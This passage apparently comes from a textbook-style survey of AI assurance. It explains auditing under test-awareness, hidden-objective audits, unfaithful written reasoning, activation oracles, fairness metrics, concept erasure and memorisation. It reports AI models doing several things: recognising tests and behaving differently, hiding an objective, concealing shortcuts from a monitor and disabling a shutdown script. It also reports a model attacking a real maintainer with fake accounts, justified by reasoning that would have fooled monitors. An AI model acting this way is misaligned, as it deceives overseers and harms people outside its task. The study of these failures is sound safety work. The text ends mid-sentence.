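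Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim. A model with the aim would misbehave in 5% of the tests it didn't recognise, and a model without it would never misbehave. The chance that a model with the aim passes 100 unrecognised tests is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the model passes them all, Bayes' rule gives:

P(hidden aim | 100 passes) = (0.1 × 0.006) / (0.1 × 0.006 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.07%

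Now suppose a model with the aim recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. It misbehaves in only 0.5% of all tests, so its chance of passing 100 of them is 0.995^100, or 61%. The auditor's suspicion falls from 10% to 6.3%. Running ten times as many tests would make up the difference. But if the model recognises every test, the suspicion stays at 10% however many it passes.

It is also harder to tell whether a training method works when models can recognise tests. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises research on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they act. The method substantially reduced scheming, but part of the improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested.

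Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes, but decided that the results were not worth publishing in full. According to the system card (a developer's account of a model's tests), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often wrote in all three scenarios that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic expected that it had also recognised many of the other cases as tests without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

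### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model's activations can provide evidence that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was the company's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. When researchers subtracted an activation pattern linked to recognising tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

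Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. Both were active when the model read a series of emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these representations by steering, the model mentioned being in a test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

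The steering doesn't show that these features affected behaviour only by signalling a test. A representation of suspicious content might also make the model cautious about real phishing emails, so suppressing it could cause misbehaviour by reducing that caution.

Later models seem to distinguish tests from real use more clearly. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish the two, and that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than its predecessors did. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

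### An audit of a model with a concealed objective

Researchers can study how well audits work by giving a model a hidden aim and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents about errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. For example, the documents claimed that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

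The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about. This suggested it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim when users asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to reveal the aim. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

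The experiment showed that an audit can find an aim that the model does not reveal. It is much weaker evidence for interpretability, because every successful team also had the training data. That data contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited, and an auditor could find those documents by searching for suspicious topics. There might be no such documents for a hidden aim that arose by accident. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so its failure could have been bad luck, although it is also what one would expect if the model had learned to conceal its aim.

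### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models explain their own behaviour by writing out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activations, and Google DeepMind's researchers used it to find out why Gemini was disabling a shutdown script. But the explanation is faithful only if it includes the considerations that determined the answer, and a network can compute a great deal in its activations without writing it down.

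Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa of Google describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. During training, the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

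The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. A monitor that counted the terms would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

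In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change, rather than training in general. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Some models can also control what they write there when a user asks them to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is still better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model is unable to leave something out, though having this ability doesn't show that a model uses it to hide anything.

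### Methods that put activations into words

Activations might reveal what the written reasoning leaves out, but only if people can understand them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. An auditor runs the other model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer. The auditor then gives the oracle a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

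After the oracle's second layer, the method adds one recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. Suppose h is (10, 0) and v is (0, 200). The method shrinks v to length 10 without changing its direction, then adds it to h, so the new activation is (10, 10). Without this scaling, a long vector could overwhelm everything else the oracle was processing.

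The oracle starts as a copy of the original model. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the position the activations came from. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this took only ten hours on a single high-end processor.

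An oracle can give a fluent but wrong answer, so its answers need checking. Checking is difficult partly because activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has read. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that. If it reconstructs a film review and judges for itself that the review is positive, its correct answer doesn't show whether the original model had reached the same judgement.

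Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with known secrets. In the game of Taboo, for example, a model gives hints about a secret word that it has learned never to write. The word isn't in the prompt, so an oracle couldn't find it by reconstructing the text. During training, the oracles had never processed activations from models with such secrets.

They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a test with hidden instructions, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. In that method, researchers simply had the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

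A tool that gets the secret word wrong four times out of five can raise suspicions but can't confirm them or rule them out. The auditor also has to ask the right question, and anyone who asks for a secret word already knows there is one. Comparing two models can reduce this problem. When Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, the oracle could identify the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice, even though the prompt had nothing to do with money. But this requires a copy of the model from before the extra training.

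Natural language autoencoders, the more recent tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, produce descriptions without needing a question, but these descriptions can also be wrong. When nobody knows a model's secrets, an auditor using either tool still needs other evidence, such as a confirmed prediction about the model's behaviour.

### An attack on real people during a test

In July 2026, the effects of a hidden difference between a model's judgement and its conduct were no longer confined to simulated tests. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's skill at cyberattacks by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's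 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise.

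In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on behalf of the institute. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took one from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

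After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. The model's mistake about who was real therefore can't fully explain the attacks, because correcting it changed the model's answers but not its conduct.

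Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

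The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to the danger. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad inferences. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though human programmers who use Claude have such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so this pattern supports the hypothesis of motivated reasoning, in which the model argues for the conclusion that lets it continue the task.

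All of this evidence came from changing what the model read and examining what it wrote and did. Activations can provide evidence of whether the model also registered that it was doing something wrong. Anthropic reports in its Mythos 5 system card that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

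This makes it less plausible that the incident, which Anthropic's later assessment called "a severe form of dishonesty", was an innocent mistake. But the system card's finding is about the model's conduct in general, and doesn't establish what the model represented when it attacked this maintainer or whether strengthening that representation would have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, though they say testing this would require detailed information about the training.

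The false justifications are a practical problem for companies that monitor their models. After an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made the behaviour look acceptable. A monitor that accepts a model's account of its situation can be misled even if the model writes down everything it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model said it was in a simulation, since this model made that claim about real people.

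### METR's review of the case for low risk

Developers have to combine such evidence into a judgement about whether a model is safe enough to use. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably still prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims are wrong.

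Part of the evidence against unknown misalignment comes from tests of the models' behaviour. The company lists as one limitation that the models may recognise they are being tested more often than it believes.

In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public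 evidence suggested.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

Anthropic had similarly argued that its assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, would probably have detected coherent misalignment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that current assessments are so reliable, but thinks models at that level are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case.

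Limited capability has an advantage over good conduct as evidence of safety, because a model that can't carry out an attack in a test can't do so elsewhere either. But developers also measure capability with tests, and a model that recognised one could deliberately underperform. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The argument from limited capability also weakens as models become more capable, so a developer that relies on it will eventually need better evidence about what its models do outside tests.

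METR will have broader access in a separate investigation of other incidents. Researchers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let Anthropic employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

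## Fairness to people and groups

People who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it is fair, whereas almost everyone would want a backdoor or a hidden aim removed once they knew about it. Ordinary software assurance has no counterpart to this disagreement, since its usual problem is an incomplete specification. Fairness has several exact definitions, and engineers can test or sometimes prove whether a model meets a given one. People disagree about which definition should be the specification, and a model usually can't meet all of them.

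### Definitions that compare groups

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group 1, 500 of the applicants would default on a loan, and in group 2, 200 would. Demographic parity requires the lender to refuse the same share of each group:

P(refused | group 1) = P(refused | group 2)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of refusal for someone in group 1. Equal error rates require the lender to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

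P(refused | would repay, group 1) = P(refused | would repay, group 2)

P(approved | would default, group 1) = P(approved | would default, group 2)

Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires a refusal to be equally reliable in both groups:

P(would default | refused, group 1) = P(would default | refused, group 2)

Each of the three models below meets only one of these definitions. The figure for group 1 comes first in each cell.

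| Model | Applicants refused | Good customers refused | Defaulters approved | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: demographic parity | 30%, 30% | 12%, 17.5% | 52%, 20% | 80%, 53% |
| B: equal error rates | 50%, 32% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% |
| C: equal precision | 50%, 20% | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% |

Model A refuses 300 people in each group, but nearly half of those it refuses in group 2 would have repaid. Model B refuses good customers at the same rate in both groups, but its refusals are right much less often in group 2. Model C's refusals are right four times out of five in both groups, but it refuses good customers four times as often in group 1.

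A real lender could check only demographic parity from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposes equal opportunity, a weaker version of equal error rates. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but it sets no requirement for people who would default.

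### Definitions that compare individuals

A model can meet all three group definitions and still be arbitrary. Suppose two groups have the same default rate, and a lender's model refuses everyone who applies on a Tuesday. If the Tuesday applicants are a representative sample of both groups, the refusal rates, error rates and precision are equal for the two groups. But two people with identical finances can get different decisions because they applied on different days.

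Individual fairness rules this out. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues require that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. For a loan decision, this means that for every two applicants x and y:

|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose of lending, from 0 (the same) to 1. If two people are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Individual fairness doesn't guarantee demographic parity. If the typical member of one group is 0.3 away from the typical member of another, approval rates can differ by up to about 30 percentage points without breaking the rule.

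This approach depends on the distance measure d, which somebody has to choose. Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and that it would be public and open to revision. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a company choosing between job applicants. Two applicants each have a year's experience, but one has a bachelor's degree and the other has a master's. It is hard to say how far apart they are, or whether a third candidate is closer to one of them.

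Counterfactual fairness replaces the comparison between two people with a comparison between one person and an imagined version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as:

P(Ŷ would be y if A were a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ would be y if A were a′ | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the model's prediction, A is the protected attribute, such as race, and X is everything else known about the person. The condition must hold for every prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take. To check it, an analyst needs a causal model, which states how each variable affects the others. The analyst uses the known facts to estimate the person's unobserved background, changes A, and recalculates everything that A influences.

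A fairness test that changes a recorded attribute, such as gender, must also account for what that attribute affects. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) examines whether a man with a 60% chance of a loan would have had the same chance if he had been a woman. Because prejudice affects women's job opportunities, his female counterpart would probably have a different income too.

A model can predict every outcome correctly and still not be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of one group, who then default on loans more often because they are out of work. A model that predicted every default correctly would have equal error rates and equal precision between the groups, but some of the people it refused would have had a job, and repaid, if they had belonged to the other group.

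The definition depends on the causal model being correct, which Kusner and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that somebody must first decide which imagined worlds to consider and how close each is to the real one. Those decisions are as open to dispute as the choice of d.

### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a model that American courts have used to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were right, and that the equal precision Northpointe defended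 led to the imbalance ProPublica found.

The proof is a single equation, given here in terms of loans:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the precision: the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model approves.
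- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good customers whom the model refuses.

The equation comes from counting refusals in a group of N people. Of these, pN would default, and the model refuses a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct refusals. For each correct refusal, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of good customers refused. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the total number of good customers, gives the FPR.

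Model C has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, so the last two terms multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. In group 1, half the applicants would default, so p/(1 − p) is 1 and the FPR is 20%. In group 2, a fifth would default, so p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the FPR is 5%. The lender can equalize the FPRs only by letting the PPV or FNR differ between the groups. A more accurate model would narrow the gap, but only a perfect one would close it.

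In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the precision and false negative rates had been the same for both groups, this difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for probability scores, without any cut-off between high and low risk. Their first condition is that a score of 30%, for example, means a 30% chance of reoffending in each group. The other two are that people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base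 rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

These results show that no model can satisfy every measure at once, but they leave open which one to give up. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that people are too quick to infer a conflict between values from a conflict between measures. The outcome a model predicts is often a stand-in for what people care about. For example, arrest records depend partly on where police patrol, so a model that predicts arrests accurately may predict crime badly. Correcting such a stand-in can improve both the decisions and their fairness, even if the model's measured accuracy falls. Fazelpour also notes that equally accurate models can differ in fairness, so a lender may be able to find a fairer model without losing accuracy.

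### What an attribution leaves out

Counting outcomes is the most direct way to find a disparity between groups, if the lender knows who belongs to which group. Looking inside the model could help explain or remove the disparity.

The loan model doesn't use nationality. But someone who moved to the country two years ago has lived at their current address for at most two years, which earns 4 points. Even with no missed payments, this person needs an income of $40,000 to reach 20 points. An applicant with six years at the same address needs only $20,000. Years at the address therefore stands in for recent immigration, which makes it a proxy.

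Leaving out the protected attribute doesn't prevent group disparities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research on commercial hiring tools, which found that disparities can arise even when the model never receives protected attributes. Leaving the attribute out can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents from whether people drive red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, but so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else, so the insurer overestimates their risk.

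Suppose a driver's preference for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to a particular racial group. A member of that group with an aggressiveness of 2 has a preference of 3, and a model given only the preference will charge them too much. A model also given the driver's race can learn to subtract the 1 and charge equally aggressive drivers the same.

A Shapley attribution for the loan applicant with one year at their address gives that input a share of −10. The share would be the same for a recent immigrant as for someone who had moved across town. The attribution correctly identifies the input that lowered the score, but nothing in the model records what that input stands for. To find out, the lender would need outside information, such as how long recent immigrants and other applicants have typically lived at their addresses.

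The lender would still have to decide whether using the input is unfair. The model may have equal precision for immigrants and everyone else, which would make it fair by the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. But it would probably fail counterfactual fairness, since many immigrants would have lived at one address for longer if they had been born in the country.

### Erasing a concept

In a larger network, an engineer can try to remove the protected attribute from the activations so that later layers can't use it. Researchers call this concept erasure. In the simplest method, projection, the engineer averages the activations for each group, finds the direction from one average to the other, and removes that direction from everyone's activations, as when ablating a feature.

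Suppose each person's activations are two numbers that average zero over everyone. The second number is unrelated to gender, and the first is one more than the second for women and one less for men. A woman might have (4, 3) and a man (2, 3). The averages for women and men differ only in the first number, so projection sets it to zero and both people end up with (0, 3). This removes gender, along with everything else that later layers might have read from the first number.

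*LEACE* (2023) presents a method that removes less. It applies this formula to each person's activations x:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the direction related to the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the example, LEACE turns both people's activations into (3, 3). It removes only the 1 that came from gender from the first number.

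LEACE makes the groups' average activations equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. Equal averages are provably both necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting a person's group better than a constant guess.

This guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If women's activations were −1 or 1 equally often and men's were always 0, both averages would be 0, but a classifier that squared the activation could tell the groups apart perfectly. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to do the same. The researchers who developed LEACE suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier would damage other information unless one knew in detail how the data arose.

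One experiment used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, from which a linear classifier predicted each person's profession. For each profession, the experiment measured the gap between genders in how often the classifier recognised it, then combined these gaps across professions. Erasing gender reduced the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This reversed most of the improvement in fairness, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from the erased activations.

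These biographies may also be too easy a test. Researchers used the same collection in the experiment with professors and nurses, where they removed 55 gender-related features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that sparse autoencoders weren't needed to remove the bias there, and that more complex datasets have since given promising results.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a further gap in the guarantee. It studied hospitals that share the activations for chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The activations also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment that the hospital may want to keep private. After LEACE, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

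For example, suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 30% of those without one, and that the diagnosis adds 10 to some score computed from the activations. The average score would then be 8 for patients with a tube and 3 for those without. Making these averages equal while keeping the diagnosis readable would require patients with a tube to score 5 lower than patients with the same diagnosis but no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis could use this difference to guess who has a tube.

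He and colleagues prove that this always happens when the attribute and the task are associated and a linear classifier can still do the task. As in Chouldechova's equation, the conflict comes from unequal base rates. Their alternative erases the attribute separately within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on the X-rays, but it leaves whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. The guarantees of both methods cover only the data used to fit them, not new patients.

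### Hiring decisions by language models

The most practical test of erasure has been in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They gave each model the same CVs under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and compared the interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

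With simple prompts, the instructions worked and the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With Meta's description, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 for some combinations of model, context and instruction. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. It persisted when the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from Meta's description.

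Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap under Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the suggested race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who read these explanations would have found no sign of bias, but comparing interview rates exposed it.

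To edit the models internally, the researchers used a separate set of artificial examples to find a direction for race and one for gender in each layer. For each direction u, they changed the activations v at every token:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average activations along the gender direction. If the averages were 6 for female candidates and 2 for male candidates, the edit would set every candidate's value to 4. Setting the value to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

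The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the CVs had no names and suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni group, such as that of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black. Deleting names from CVs would not have removed this cue. The researchers had found the directions without using colleges, so this is good evidence that the edit can deal with some proxies.

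The edit had modest side effects. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias. The method needs access to the weights, so the researchers tried it on only four open models. They considered two races and two genders, and their prompts usually left out the detailed job description that a real employer would give. They compared the edit with prompting, and suggest that fine-tuning might also reduce some of the bias. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

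Other evidence supports parts of these results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. It cites a study that found the opposite, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the choice of audit method can matter about as much as demographic bias. Internal edits haven't always worked so well. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two smaller models that removed about half of the racial bias but carried over poorly to prompts with a different format. An employer that makes such an edit would therefore need to measure interview rates again with its own prompts.

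### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

Many decisions about loans and jobs involve a person who sees a model's advice and can overrule it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help such people. The researchers asked 350 participants to judge whether loan applicants would repay, using advice from a model deliberately biased against women. The model used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's university, sometimes a women's college, for others. Among the applicants each participant saw, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

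Some participants also saw how much each input contributed to the prediction. These explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women and so made less equal decisions. Noticing that the model was unfair didn't stop them from following it. Their decisions were also more accurate, but this does little to justify them, because the researchers built the data so that women repaid less often.

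Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model was biased. Some participants whose model used the university also learned which universities were associated with women. Without explanations, this extra information made people more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions didn't become more equal. With explanations, people told about the university model's bias recognised it more often and accepted more women. Knowing that the university lowered a score became useful once people also knew that a model could use it as a proxy for gender. The lender's staff would also need to know that years at the address can be a proxy for recent immigration.

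Goyal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they lost access to the model. This suggests that people may learn a bias from an explanation as well as detect one.

Even accurate information can make an unfair model more convincing. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the predictions of a model for the American bar exam, which were that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

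All participants saw the same predictions, along with varying amounts of correct but irrelevant information. Those who saw the most agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Among the 28 people who saw the least, 12 raised a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in each of the other two groups. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender. The study was small, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant for only one of its four questions about fairness, the one about race.

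An unscrupulous developer could also design explanations that make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that explanations produced with only black-box access can't reliably certify that a model is fair. In the bar exam study, simply counting the model's predictions by race and gender would have exposed its rule.

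## Privacy and the removal of personal data

If a borrower asks the lender to delete their record, an engineer can remove the row from the customer database and run a query to confirm that it is gone. The lender's loan model has no such row to delete. The borrower's record changed the model's weights during training, but thousands of other records changed the same weights, so nobody can subtract its contribution from the final values.

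A model with three weights can't store much about anyone, but a large language model has enough weights to reproduce whole passages of its training text, including names and addresses. Nobody can identify which weights store a particular passage.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised a training passage if it gives that passage a much higher probability than similar text it was not trained on. Extraction means prompting the model to output a memorised passage. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be harmful even if the model never outputs the record. For example, if a lender trained a model only on records of people in debt counselling, showing that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they had been in debt.

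A model may also complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, with 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the training data's cut-off. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model got the next ten exactly right for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction. When the model had to continue for 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

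Memorisation rates differ for other models and methods. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and notes that repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely.

Cooper and colleagues also used the probability of each 50-token continuation to test whether a passage was in the training data. With a threshold that wrongly flagged about 0.1% of new passages, the test flagged only about 2.7% of the training passages. The lack of a flag is therefore very weak evidence that a passage wasn't in the training data.

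Memorised text can also be almost impossible to extract. If a model produces a passage with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10^−21 chance of producing a passage on each attempt, an attacker would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it. At a thousand attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author to work out which probabilities were too high to be ordinary prediction. But an attacker limited to 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book.

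Later training can make memorised data easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked language models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public during an investigation. They left out addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the right address for 15.5% of the employees. After they trained it to answer about 1,000 factual questions that contained no personal data, it gave the right address for 37%.

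The model never produced the addresses that the researchers had invented for fictional employees, and it refused to answer as often as before, so it hadn't simply become more willing to guess. A company that had tested the original model for leaks would therefore need to test it again after any further training, even on harmless data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data, so nobody has to test for each possible leak. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ only in one person's data. A training procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

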